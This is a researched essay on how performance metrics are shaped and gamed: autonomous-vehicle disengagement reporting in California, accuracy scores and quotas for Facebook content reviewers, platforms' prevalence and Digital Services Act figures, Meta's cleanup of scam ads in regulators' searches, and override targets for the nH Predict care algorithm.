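All three duties and the monthly mileage reports start 120 days after the regulations take effect. If the regulations took effect on the day of the announcement, the start date was 26 August 2026. The last annual disengagement report would have covered December 2025 to November 2026 and been due in January 2027, after the repeal. Takeovers between December 2025 and late August 2026 may therefore never appear in either kind of regular report.

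The DMV said it made the change because drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons, so it no longer considered disengagements the most meaningful measure of safety. It wanted data on "actual performance issues rather than operational decisions or conservative safety practices". It also wanted to spare companies unnecessary reporting.

Much of this argument came from the companies. The California DMV describes the industry as "collectively opposed" to expanding disengagement reports. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the department supported commenters who wanted to report system failures instead. The companies had an interest in reporting less, but their criticism was correct, because caution raises the number of disengagements.

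### Which incentives remain

The new rules help companies with cautious drivers most. A company can tell its drivers to take over whenever they have doubts, without publishing a worse figure for each false alarm. Apple's old policy would no longer put it at the top of a public list. This weakens the main reason Koopman gave for why companies would tell their drivers to wait.

The January draft also requires companies to report system failures regardless of what a simulation predicts. Under this rule, a company could no longer leave out a takeover because the car probably would not have hit the pedestrian.

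But a system failure still counts only if the driver takes over. Letting faults pass on empty roads, as Starsky's driver did, would have improved this figure too, as would telling drivers to take over only to prevent a crash.

The company also has to decide what counts as a malfunction. Software can misjudge a pedestrian's path even when every component is working as designed, because the design is not good enough. Khan and colleagues summarise a study of the 2021 disengagement reports that attributed 69% of disengagements to such limitations and 14% to faults. The rest were unclear or were cases where the system had correctly switched itself off.

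Companies that report only faults will leave out most of the problems with their software. Including limitations would result in almost six times as many reported cases. The words "degraded or inhibited" support including limitations, but "malfunction" could support reporting only faults. Until the DMV settles this, two companies with identical cars could publish very different figures.

A company may also have trouble telling whether a driver took over out of caution or because the car failed. In the crosswalk example, the driver braked before it was clear whether the car would. If the company calls this a precaution, it doesn't have to report it. The DMV can ask for more information about a reported failure, which under the January draft includes sensor data from the preceding 30 seconds, but it is much harder for the DMV to ask about a takeover it doesn't know about.

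Companies still have reasons to want a low number. To apply for permission to test without a driver, a company must tell the DMV how many system failures it had over the previous year and fully describe what contributed to each. The public may also rank companies by the new figure, as it did by the old one.

The new monthly report on system failures contains less detail than the DMV had originally planned for disengagements. It includes the date, place and cause, but not the software version in use at the time. The abandoned proposal would have included the version, which would have helped outsiders see whether a change in the figure followed an update.

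Hard braking has a numerical threshold, so it is more difficult for companies to influence the count through classification. But only braking in self-driving mode counts, so if a driver takes over before the software brakes hard, the company has no braking event to report. This gives companies a reason to encourage early takeovers, which is probably good for road safety, but attentive drivers can then keep the software's late braking out of the reports. The speed limit condition excludes many city streets, where pedestrians are most common. The DMV chose it because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads, and because it did not want reports of harmless or sensible braking to mislead the public.

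Immobilisation reports cover cars without a safety driver, but they also depend partly on what people do. A remote assistant can advise a stuck car without driving it, and the January draft lists this help among the efforts to move a car before anyone drives it. If the advice works, the company may have no immobilisation to report. More remote assistants could therefore lower the reported figure even if the software gets stuck just as often. Other road users would still benefit because fewer cars would block the street.

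## Quotas and accuracy scores for content reviewers

In 2019 Cognizant, a professional services company, employed about 1,000 people in Phoenix, Arizona, and 800 in Tampa, Florida, to review posts for Facebook. Facebook judged them mainly by an accuracy score, the share of sampled decisions that an auditor marked as correct. This score should be harder to distort than a count of safety drivers' takeovers, because an auditor can recheck a post that a reviewer left up, while a driver's decision to do nothing usually leaves no trace. But reviewers and their managers can still raise the score without making better decisions.

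### From a reviewer's decision to a score

For *The Trauma Floor*, an article in the technology publication The Verge, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees at the Phoenix site. One reviewer, identified by the pseudonym Miguel, worked through a queue of posts that arrived in no particular order, deciding whether each one broke Facebook's rules and, if so, which rule. Choosing the wrong rule counted as an error even if the post had to come down.

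Miguel made about 1,500 decisions a week, and Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of them for an audit. A Cognizant auditor, who earned a dollar an hour more than Miguel, judged these posts again. Full-time Facebook employees then checked some of the auditor's decisions.

If the auditor marked a decision wrong, Miguel could appeal. Reviewers called this "getting the point back". Reviewers whose score fell below 95 risked losing their jobs. Cognizant offered them coaching before firing them, but three former moderators told Newton that the coaching was often a pretext for pushing people out.

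Input, summarising a VICE News report on Facebook's moderators, gives a limit of four or five mistakes a month, or a 2% failure rate. At that rate, four or five mistakes correspond to 200 to 250 audited decisions a month, about as many as in Phoenix.

Such a small sample makes an individual's weekly score unreliable. Suppose an auditor would agree with 97% of a reviewer's decisions in the long run. If the auditor checks 55 decisions a week, three disagreements bring the score below 95%, and this would happen by chance in about 23% of weeks. A reviewer with a long-run rate of 92% would still score above 95% in about 17% of weeks. Managers who act on a single week's score will therefore punish some good reviewers and overlook some weak ones.

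### Tampa's score of 92

Each site had a target too. Newton reported that Phoenix had a target of 95% and usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s. In June 2019 The Verge published Newton's second investigation, *Bodies in Seats*, about the Tampa site. Tampa's target was 98%, which Packt Hub describes as a term of Cognizant's contract. The site scored around 92 and was Facebook's worst-performing site in North America. Chance cannot explain the gap between Tampa's score and its target, because 800 reviewers audited at the Phoenix rate would produce about 44,000 audited decisions a week.

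Auditors agreed with about 92% of the Tampa decisions they checked, including decisions to leave harmless posts up. Other outlets misread this score. The radio station WCVU (2019) reported that Tampa was "filtering out just 92 percent of the bad stuff". According to TheWrap's *Facebook Moderators Suffer ‘Sweatshop’ Work Conditions, Ex-Employee Says*, the site hit its target 92% of the time.

Like any agreement score, 92% can be much higher than the share of rule-breaking posts that reviewers catch. If 100 of 1,000 posts break the rules, reviewers who miss 50 of them and wrongly remove 30 harmless posts would still agree with a perfect auditor on 92% of posts.

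Facebook's response dealt mostly with how its contractors treated their employees. In *Our Commitment to Our Content Reviewers*, Osofsky, Facebook's vice president of global operations, wrote that contracts required good facilities and wellness breaks, and he promised regular compliance audits. After the Tampa investigation, a spokesperson again said that Facebook would audit its partners' sites. These audits would check working conditions but not whether the accuracy score was a good measure.

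In October 2019 Cognizant announced that it would leave content moderation because some of the work did not fit its strategic vision. Newton (2019) reported in *A Facebook content moderation vendor is quitting the business* that the Phoenix and Tampa sites would close after 1 March 2020.

### Agreement is not correctness

Miguel told Newton that "accuracy is only judged by agreement". If Miguel and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, the decision would count as correct. When the reviewer is right and the auditor is wrong, the reviewer loses a point.

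It is sometimes hard to say whether a reviewer or an auditor is right about a post. Barrett (2020), in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, a report from New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes a dispute over an image of a baby with closed eyes and an adult's foot on its chest. Christopher Gray, a reviewer in Dublin, thought the image showed a violent death and deleted it. The auditor saw too little evidence that the baby was dead, marked Gray's decision as an error, and restored the image.

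Reviewers can also lose points because the rules have changed. During events such as the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, managers in Phoenix would tell moderators to remove a video and then, a few hours later, to leave it up. These messages appeared out of order in an internal news feed. Six current and former employees told Newton that they had made mistakes because an outdated post was at the top of the feed.

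Facebook writes the rules, so when its own staff checked a decision, their agreement could reasonably count as correctness. For the other decisions, the score measured agreement between two employees of the same contractor, who might both have misunderstood what Facebook wanted.

Newton describes how this could happen. Facebook's rules did not explicitly cover erotic asphyxiation, and a team leader in Phoenix declared that images of choking could stay up unless the fingers pressed into the skin. A reviewer and an auditor who both followed this rule would agree, whether or not Facebook would have approved of it. Managers also discouraged employees from taking questions to Facebook, apparently for fear of annoying their client.

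The choice of auditors may make shared mistakes last longer. According to Input, the auditors were moderators with above-average quality scores. This probably selects careful people, but it also selects those who agreed most with the previous auditors.

### Three ways to raise the score

Suppose auditors check 1,000 decisions by a site's reviewers, 800 about easy posts and 200 about hard ones. On the easy posts, the auditors are always right and the reviewers make 10 mistakes. On the hard posts, the reviewers are right 75% of the time and the auditors 80%, and the two groups' mistakes are independent.

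The reviewers and auditors agree on 790 easy posts and 130 hard ones, so the site's score is 92%, the same as Tampa's, although the reviewers made 940 correct decisions. On 10 of the hard posts, the reviewer and the auditor are both wrong, and the score counts these decisions as correct.

| Change at the site | Accuracy score | Correct decisions on the 1,000 posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 940 |
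| Reviewers learn to predict the auditors | 97.0% | 938 |
| Reviewers win two-thirds of their disputes | 97.3% | 940 |
| Half of the hard posts go to an equally good team elsewhere | 95.0% | 940 |
| Reviewers become right on 85% of hard posts | 93.2% | 960 |

Only the last change improves the decisions, and it raises the score least.

In the second row, reviewers have learned to give the auditors' answer on 90% of hard posts. They copy the auditors' mistakes as well as their good decisions, so the number of posts that both get wrong rises from 10 to 36. The same training would be worthwhile if the auditors were much better than the reviewers. If the auditors were right on 95% of hard posts, it would produce 962 correct decisions. In Phoenix, managers walked the floor to explain the correct decision when moderators had reached the wrong consensus. This is ordinary training, not evidence of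 gaming, but its value depends on whether the managers were right.

The third row uses an estimate from Clifford Jeudy, a former reviewer in Tampa, who told Barrett that two-thirds of his "errors" were overturned on appeal. In the example, the reviewers were right in only 30 of the 80 disagreements. A fair appeals process would overturn only those 30 "errors", for a score of 95%. Overturning two-thirds of the 80 would count at least 23 wrong decisions as correct.

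Jeudy's estimate could mean that Tampa's auditors were often wrong or that they gave in under pressure. There is some evidence of pressure. Two former auditors in Phoenix told Newton that moderators regularly lobbied them to reverse decisions, although this was against the rules. One said moderators had waited by his car and threatened to beat him up, and he began bringing a gun to work. Debrynna Garrett, a former moderator in Tampa who was suing Facebook and Cognizant, told Barrett that disputes there occasionally ended in fistfights.

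These reviewers were trying to keep their jobs, and nothing in the interviews suggests that Cognizant encouraged them in order to improve its figures. In Phoenix, Cognizant even made appeals harder by requiring a policy specialist to approve each one before it reached the auditor.

The fourth row requires control over who gets which posts. Reviewers in Phoenix had little chance to avoid hard posts, because the software chose what they saw next. Whoever assigns the queues could direct hard posts away from a site much more easily, and might have a good reason, such as sending posts in Burmese to people who read Burmese. The score would then rise at one site and fall at another.

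Both Cognizant sites stayed below their targets despite these opportunities. Either the sites made little use of them, or their reviewers and auditors would have agreed even less often without them.

### Speed and volume targets

Reviewers also had to work fast. Miguel spent less than 30 seconds on each post and reviewed up to 400 a day. He had no formal quota, but managers asked for an explanation when his number fell into the 200s. He could ask a specialist about a difficult post, but this took time.

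In their *Amended Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, Garrett, Roberts, Dixon and colleagues (2020) alleged that the pressure increased in mid-2019, after Facebook showed its contractors a comparison of their productivity with Cognizant at the bottom. They said Cognizant then expected employees to review 300 posts a day and began to discipline them for low production and for taking too much "wellness" time, the few minutes a day they had to recover from disturbing posts. Both companies denied wrongdoing.

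Gray, who worked in Dublin for another contractor, CPL Resources, told Barrett that team leaders set daily plans of 30 to 60 seconds per post, which came to 600 to 800 posts in an eight-hour shift and up to 1,000 when the queue was long. Facebook told Barrett that its contractors did not enforce quotas and encouraged reviewers to take as much time as they needed. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a daily plan can work as a quota without being called one.

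Gray and another Dublin moderator, Sean Burke, said that CPL let them go because their accuracy scores had fallen to the mid-90s. They therefore had to work fast and agree with the auditor almost every time.

Employers can also raise output by requiring reviewers to spend more of each day viewing posts. According to The Intercept's *Weeks After PTSD Settlement, Facebook Moderators Ordered to Spend More Time Viewing* (2020), the contractor Accenture told many North American moderators to spend 6.3 hours a day actively reviewing, up from 5.5. The extra 48 minutes applied to teams who looked at images of child abuse, and moderators said they had previously used some of that time to recover. Accenture's emails attributed the change to a new contract with Facebook. Facebook denied raising its guidance on production hours, and Accenture said Facebook had not told it to make any change.

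The longer hours also applied to a team that helped train Facebook's moderation software. If tired reviewers on that team made more mistakes, the software might learn to repeat them.

Valera Zaicev, who worked in Dublin reviewing posts from the former Soviet republics, gives the clearest account of how speed affects decisions. At first he worked in Facebook's building and had to review 60 to 80 posts a day, many of them in several languages. After CPL moved him to another building, his target rose to 350. Over a full eight-hour shift, the old target allowed an average of six to eight minutes per post, and the new one allowed about 80 seconds.

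Zaicev told Barrett that the quality of the work fell, and that moderators under this kind of pressure typically leave up material that perhaps should come down. If he is right, a higher quota lowers the hit rate, and some harmful posts spread widely before anyone looks at them again.

Other things changed along with Zaicev's target, so his experience doesn't isolate the target's effect. He lost daily contact with Facebook employees who knew the region, and his new supervisors did not recognise local slurs or terrorist organisations. Laboratory experiments generally find that people make more mistakes when they have to answer faster, but they don't measure how many more a reviewer makes at 80 seconds than at seven minutes. To find out, a company could randomly assign reviewers in the same building to different targets and compare their decisions on the same posts.

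### Why measured work crowds out the rest

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. When working on one task leaves less time or energy for another, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. This happens even if the worker is honest and the measurement is accurate.

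With one measured and one unmeasured task, the best reward *b* for each unit of measured output is:

b = (B₁ − s·B₂) / (1 + r·σ²·g)

*B₁* is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and *B₂* is the same for the unmeasured task. The worker gives up *s* units of unmeasured effort for every extra unit of measured effort. In the denominator, *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, *σ²* is the random error in the measurement, and *g* describes how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome.

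Suppose an employer measures how quickly reviewers get through posts, but not how carefully they think about hard ones. If an extra unit of careful thought is worth twice as much as an extra unit of speed, and each extra unit of speed reduces careful thought by half a unit, the net value of an extra unit of speed is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. The employer should then offer no reward for speed. If each extra unit of speed reduced careful thought by a whole unit, the best reward would be negative.

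The accuracy score was supposed to protect careful thought, but it did so only weakly. Managers could count every post that Miguel finished, but an auditor checked only about 4% of his decisions. Rushing a hard post was certain to save him time and unlikely to lose him a point. The formula also suggests tying only weak rewards to a noisy measure, and a score from 55 decisions is very noisy.

Some useful work did not count towards either number. A reviewer who noticed a gap in the rules and reported it to Facebook might have prevented thousands of wrong decisions, but would have gained nothing and lost time. The model would predict results like the invented rule about choking.

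Holmström and Milgrom's formula does not fit this case exactly, because it covers pay that rises with output, and Cognizant's reviewers in Phoenix earned a flat $15 an hour. But the threat of losing one's job can have a similar effect to a bonus. The argument for weak rewards also assumes that people will do some unmeasured work anyway. This seems plausible for reviewers like Gray, who told Barrett that he had started the job feeling that he was there to protect users.

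Holmström and Milgrom also suggest separating tasks that are easy to measure from those that are not. For content moderation, this could mean setting quotas for spam but not for threats in several languages. Zaicev's original job resembled the work without quotas, since its target was low and experts were nearby.

### The case for audits and quotas

Without audits, what happens to a post would depend too much on who reviewed it. Two people could post the same joke, and one of the posts might be removed because its reviewer was stricter. Monika Bickert, who ran Facebook's content policy, told Barrett that highly specific rules made it possible to apply policies to billions of posts a day. Audits check whether reviewers follow those rules instead of their own opinions.

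This was a real risk in Phoenix, where several moderators told Newton that colleagues had begun to believe the conspiracy videos they were reviewing. An audit could catch a reviewer who lets videos through because of such beliefs, provided the auditor does not share them, but one of the people promoting the idea of a flat Earth in Phoenix was an auditor.

Moderators also made enough errors to justify checking their work. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, conceded in 2018 that moderators made the wrong decision in more than one in ten cases. Barrett criticised the accuracy scores as much less reliable than they seem, but still called internal auditing a good idea.

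Quotas have a simpler justification, because harmful posts stay up while they wait for review. Barrett reports that 15,000 reviewers handled a system receiving more than three million reported items a day. If people had to review every item and worked five days a week, each would have to review 280 a day, close to the 300 that Cognizant allegedly demanded. At Zaicev's original pace of about 70 a day, Facebook would have needed 60,000 reviewers.

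Barrett recommended doubling the number of moderators, which would bring the average down to 140 posts a day, or nearly three and a half minutes each. This suggests the quotas depended as much on how many people Facebook was willing to pay for as on how the contractors managed them. If a contractor dropped its quota without hiring anyone, users would get more careful decisions but wait longer for them.

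### Job cuts and automation in 2025 and 2026

Companies have since done the opposite. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, reported that TikTok planned to cut 667 jobs in Ireland, 40% of its staff there, mostly in trust and safety. TikTok had already dismissed 300 moderation staff in London, 300 in the Netherlands and 150 in Germany. The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) reported that new posts will offset some of the Irish cuts, for a net loss of about 300 workers.

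A union's open letter, which Israel quotes, lists rule writers and experts on local languages among those at risk in Dublin. When reviewers and auditors disagree about what a rule means, they need these people.

A contractor laid off 2,062 workers in Barcelona in 2025 after its contract to moderate content for Meta ended (The Straits Times, *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs*, 2026). Meta employees told the Guardian that some of the company's own moderation teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (Heer, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, 2026).

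Software has taken over many review decisions, so job cuts do not necessarily mean more work for the reviewers who remain. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that Meta said AI already did 50% of its content review. That headline overstates the plan, which is for AI to do more than 90% of the review work for specific content formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

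Automation can change reviewers' accuracy scores even if the reviewers work as before. In the example with 1,000 posts, suppose the software takes the easiest posts first. Once it handles half of them, people are left with 300 easy posts and 200 hard ones, and their score falls from 92% to about 85%. Once it handles 90%, only hard posts are left, and the score is 65%. If the company kept a 98% target, reviewers could meet it only by agreeing with the auditors far more often, whether or not the auditors were right.

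Much less public information is available about reviewers' current targets than about job cuts. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) argued that companies should explain targets clearly and let moderators question any that seem unreasonable. This suggests that targets still cause conflict, but it does not show whether they have become stricter.

Meta has also used human reviewers as a benchmark for the AI systems replacing them. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a company statement that its newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. The quoted statement does not include how long the human reviewers had for each post or who decided what counted as a mistake. If the reviewers had 30 seconds per post, some of the AI's advantage may come from the quota, and giving them more time could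 reduce that advantage.

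## How reviewers' instructions change platforms' published figures

Reviewers' decisions also affect the figures that platforms publish about themselves. The main one is prevalence, the share of all content views that are of rule-breaking content. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) calls prevalence the company's most important metric because it covers what moderation missed. This makes it more informative than a count of removals. Meta has also submitted prevalence figures to Ofcom, the British communications regulator. But measuring prevalence still requires people to decide which posts break the rules, and they do so under the company's instructions.

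### How a platform estimates prevalence

According to Meta's methodology page, *Prevalence*, the company samples views on Facebook or Instagram, has people label the content as violating or not, and divides the number of violating views by the total. If 20 out of 10,000 views show violating content, prevalence is 0.20%. Meta counts views because a post may reach nobody or a million people.

A platform might sample 100,000 views and find that 150 are of content that clearly breaks the rules, 100 are of doubtful content, and the rest are of clearly harmless content. For this sample, the platform would report a prevalence of 0.15% if its labellers had to treat doubtful content as harmless, and 0.25% if they had to treat it as violating.

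The 95% confidence ranges are about 0.13% to 0.17% under the first rule and 0.22% to 0.28% under the second. They don't overlap, so a platform that switched rules would report a statistically significant change even though its content was the same. A larger sample would narrow the ranges but wouldn't remove the difference between them.

Meta acknowledges that labellers make mistakes, and it may have two people label the same content and a third settle any disagreement. This works well against random errors. If each person independently misses 10% of violations, this process misses about 3%. But all three follow the same instructions, so the check cannot remove the effect of a rule on how to label doubtful cases.

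### Reviewer training at Meta

In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta reported that the prevalence of nudity and of violent content had risen on both Facebook and Instagram, as had bullying on Facebook. It attributed the increases largely to improvements in reviewer training and workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples.

In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta gave the same reason, a change in labelling, for another rise. The prevalence of nudity on Instagram increased by about half in the last quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Violent content on Facebook fell by about a fifth in the same quarter, which Meta credited to adjustments in its detection technology. The change in labelling therefore had a larger effect than the change in detection, and readers could not have known which change affected which figure without Meta's explanation.

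The new training made Meta's figures look worse, and Meta disclosed it, so the change is not evidence of gaming. If the training made labels more accurate, the earlier figures were too low.

In March 2026 Meta announced that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to help measure prevalence. The next one, the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), showed that the prevalence of nudity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credited language models it had deployed to close gaps in enforcement. That may be right, but if AI tools also began labelling the samples during this period, the change in labelling could account for some of the fall. Meta could check by having the old and new labellers judge the same sample.

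*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system in which a language model labels sampled content following written policy prompts. Its developers check the labels against a gold set of examples whose correct labels they have already settled. Rewriting the prompt is like retraining every labeller at once. Using similar models to remove posts and to measure prevalence adds another risk, because a harmful post that both models misjudge will stay up and be counted as harmless.

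### Sexual images of people of uncertain age

In March 2022 the New York Times reported that a training document for Facebook moderators at the contractor Accenture told them to "err on the side of an adult" if they could not tell the age of a person in a sexual image. Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, confirmed the policy to the newspaper, according to Peters's Verge article *Facebook moderators ‘err on the side of an adult’*. *Internet.gov*, a 2021 article in the California Law Review, had already described the rule based on interviews with three current and former moderators, who called it "bumping up" and all disagreed with it.

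US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which refers cases to law enforcement. Engadget explains that Facebook may remove a sexual image of an adult but doesn't report it to outside authorities. The rule therefore affects whether the police hear about a possible victim, even when Facebook takes the image down.

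Suppose moderators see 4,000 images that clearly show minors and 1,000 doubtful ones, of which 200 show minors.

| Rule for doubtful images | Reports | Images of minors not reported | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an adult | 4,000 | 200 | 0 |
| Assume a minor | 5,000 | 0 | 800 |

A company that checked only its reports would find no errors under the first rule, because every report is correct. Under the second rule, only 84% of the reports are correct, but the clearinghouse hears about every child.

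Davis said the policy protected the privacy of people who post sexual images of adults, and that a mistaken accusation could be "life-changing". The company also wanted to avoid false reports that could hinder investigations of real abuse. These are serious reasons, since in the example up to 800 innocent people could come under suspicion. With these numbers, reporting all the doubtful images would be the better policy only if failing to report an image of a child were more than four times as bad as making a false report.

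Other companies weighed these harms differently. According to The Independent's *Facebook could be letting inappropriate pictures of children through moderation, report alleges*, Apple, Snap and TikTok told the Times that they report doubtful images. Facebook's default for restricting nudity was the opposite of its default for reporting. Meta (2019) explained at a policy meeting that when it was hard to tell whether someone was an adult, it always assumed they were a minor and gave extra protection. The two defaults are compatible if wrongly restricting a picture does much less harm than wrongly reporting someone for child abuse.

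Moderators also had a personal reason to avoid reporting doubtful cases. They told the Times that they would get negative performance reviews if they made too many erroneous reports. An investigation can reveal that a report was false, but if a moderator mistakes a child for an adult, there is no report to investigate. One former moderator said that the team eventually stopped raising doubtful cases.

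*Internet.gov* concludes that the policy almost certainly caused underreporting, but that the reason for the policy was unclear. It suggests the reason may have been that Facebook looks better if it reports less abuse. Meta's response to the Times makes this less likely, because a spokesperson boasted that the company reported more material than all other tech platforms combined. The policy therefore lowered a number that Meta wanted to be high. Meta made 27 million reports in 2021, so if there had been one doubtful image for every hundred reports, the policy would have applied to 270,000 images.

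### Scam advertisements in regulators' searches

Regulators oversee platforms from outside, and a company can influence what they see. In 2024 Japanese regulators were upset about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta feared Japan would force it to verify the identity of every advertiser. Reuters investigated internal documents and described the company's response in *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), first published at the end of 2025.

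The regulators were checking Meta's progress by searching its Ad Library, a public database of advertisements. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find scams in the library. Staff then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. In the documents, they wrote about managing the "prevalence perception" of scams and making problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

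Within a few months, staff reported finding fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent advertisements were decreasing, and Japan did not introduce the verification rule. The cleaner search results may have contributed to that decision, but the documents do not prove it.

Meta deleted the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library, but the deletions made regulators' usual searches a poor guide to what remained. If there are 10,000 scam advertisements and those searches find 500 of them, deleting those 500 reduces the search results to zero but the total by only 5%. If Meta deleted 500 at random instead, users would see just as much improvement, but the searches would still find about 475.

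Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told Reuters that this was not misleading. He said staff regularly check the library because fewer scams there mean fewer scams on the platform. That holds only if library searches are representative, and they stop being representative once staff clean up the results for the keywords regulators use. Stone also cited a 50% decline in user reports of scams over the past year. That is better evidence of improvement because users report the scams they come across, though their willingness to report may also have changed.

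Meta later used the tactic in other markets, including the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Staff built keyword lists for each country that were "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". They also set Meta's systems to recheck advertisements whenever they appeared in a new library search, so a regulator's search could lead to the removal of the scams it was looking for.

Meta had a lot of money at stake. Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* describes an internal projection from late 2024 that advertising for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of annual revenue, or $16 billion. Verification would also have cost money, and in Meta's tests it immediately cut scam advertisements by at most 29% in the places that required it, which looks far less impressive than search results that fall to zero.

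In this case, staff left written evidence of intent by recording whom they wanted to keep from finding the advertisements. Stone disputes that Meta was stalling regulation and describes the work as part of a broader effort against scams. Meta could have had both motives, because deleting a scam protects users regardless of why Meta chose that one.

### Accuracy figures under the Digital Services Act

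The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms have to break these down by language. Under the template in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835*, platforms report the accuracy, precision and recall of each moderation system. Precision is the share of removals that were correct, and recall is the share of violating content that the system removed.

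Large platforms first had to use this template for reports on the second half of 2025, due by the end of February 2026. Its instructions require platforms to explain and justify their indicators but do not specify who should judge whether a removal was correct.

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, publishes a report on its scanning for child abuse images alongside its Digital Services Act report. According to Snap's *Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse (CSEA) Media Scanning Report* (2026), scanning in the EU flagged 189,057 items in 2025, and the company took 61,774 enforcement actions under its policies against child sexual exploitation. Users appealed 12,246 of these actions, and Snap overturned 1,012, or 8.26% of the appeals.

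Snap itself judged these appeals, using its own policies. Some of the overturned actions may not have been errors, because Snap can overturn a correct action if its policy has since changed. The 1,012 reversals are only 1.6% of all enforcement actions. Neither percentage is a reliable error rate, since some users with good grounds for an appeal may not have appealed. The appeals also don't reveal abuse images that Snap flagged and then wrongly cleared.

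Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* cites TikTok's report that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions were "later confirmed as accurate". If TikTok's own reviewers did the confirming, the figure measures how often reviewers following the company's instructions agreed with its software, much as Cognizant's accuracy scores measured agreement between its employees.

Meta publishes the precision of its enforcement worldwide, relying on people to label samples of its removals. A rule for doubtful cases affects this figure too. Suppose that out of 1,000 removed posts, 850 clearly broke the rules, 100 were doubtful and 50 were clearly harmless. Together with the earlier sample of 100,000 views, these removals give the following figures.

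| Treatment of doubtful posts | Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers count them as violations | 0.25% | 95% |
| Labellers count them as harmless | 0.15% | 85% |
| Labellers count them as harmless, and the platform stops removing them | 0.15% | 94% |

Publishing both figures therefore gives some protection against a change that affects only the labels, because prevalence improves while precision gets worse. It gives almost none if the platform also relaxes its removal rule, because prevalence then falls by 40% and precision hardly changes, although users see at least as much doubtful content as before.

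Platforms also choose which categories to report their decisions under. The Danish Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati reviewed eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 in *Ugennemsigtige rapporter peger på huller i techgiganters indholdsmoderation* (2026). Snapchat had put 91% of the moderation decisions it made on its own initiative into "other" categories, and Facebook 70%. An outsider can hardly check how a platform treats doubtful cases of a particular kind if most of its decisions have no specific category.

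According to the European Commission, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. People outside the platforms have judged a small number of decisions. Independent dispute bodies overturned 52% of the cases they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. Users choose which disputes to take to these bodies, so the higher share does not estimate the platforms' overall error rate or prove that internal reviewers were too lenient towards their employers. To test for leniency, the dispute bodies would have to judge a random sample of the appeals the platforms rejected.

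## Pressure to agree with an algorithm's recommendation

Many organisations let an algorithm recommend a decision but leave the final choice to an employee. A choice that departs from the recommendation is called an override. A low override rate looks like evidence that the algorithm is accurate, because trained people considered each case and rarely disagreed.

An override rate of 5% could come from a tool that errs in 5% of cases and staff who correct every error, or from a tool that errs in 25% of cases and staff who correct only a fifth of the errors. An employer can lower the override rate by setting a target, disciplining people who override too often, or requiring extra paperwork for each override. As with content reviewers and their auditors, people may then agree to avoid the consequences of disagreeing.

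### nH Predict

UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, bought naviHealth in 2020. NaviHealth managed nursing home stays for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's Medicare programme for older people. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health publication STAT, investigated the company using internal documents and interviews with former employees, most of them anonymous.

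When a patient arrived at a nursing home to recover from an illness or injury, a naviHealth case manager entered the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities into a tool called nH Predict. The tool compared the patient with similar people in a database of six million and estimated how many days the patient would stay. As the predicted date approached, the case manager could press for more time or recommend that the insurer stop paying. A naviHealth physician made the final decision.

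In 2022 naviHealth gave case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the days predicted by nH Predict, its algorithm. In 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The target applied to patients' combined days, so if nH Predict allotted 10 patients a total of 100 days, they could use at most 101. If one of them needed another seven days of intravenous antibiotics, the others would have to leave a total of six days early.

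The 2023 total included "short stays", in which patients soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home. The 2022 document did not mention them. Including short stays makes the target easier to meet, so the real tightening may have been smaller than it appears from the percentages. A patient who goes back to hospital on day 2 of a predicted 10 then also frees eight days for the case manager's other patients.

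Case managers could not reliably meet such a target without influencing how long patients stayed, even if the tool were right on average. Suppose the average prediction is 17 days and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of eight days. Over 100 patients, the total error would have a standard deviation of 80 days, or almost 5% of the predicted 1,700 days. A case manager who let every patient stay as long as necessary would exceed the 3% limit about 26% of the time and the 1% limit about 42% of the time.

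Across a whole company, these differences would mostly average out, and a 1% limit would be a reasonable check that predictions were not too short overall. A naviHealth spokesperson said that the target was based on company-wide data and that the company did not use it to judge employees in isolation. But one of the documents listed the target among an individual case manager's goals for the year.

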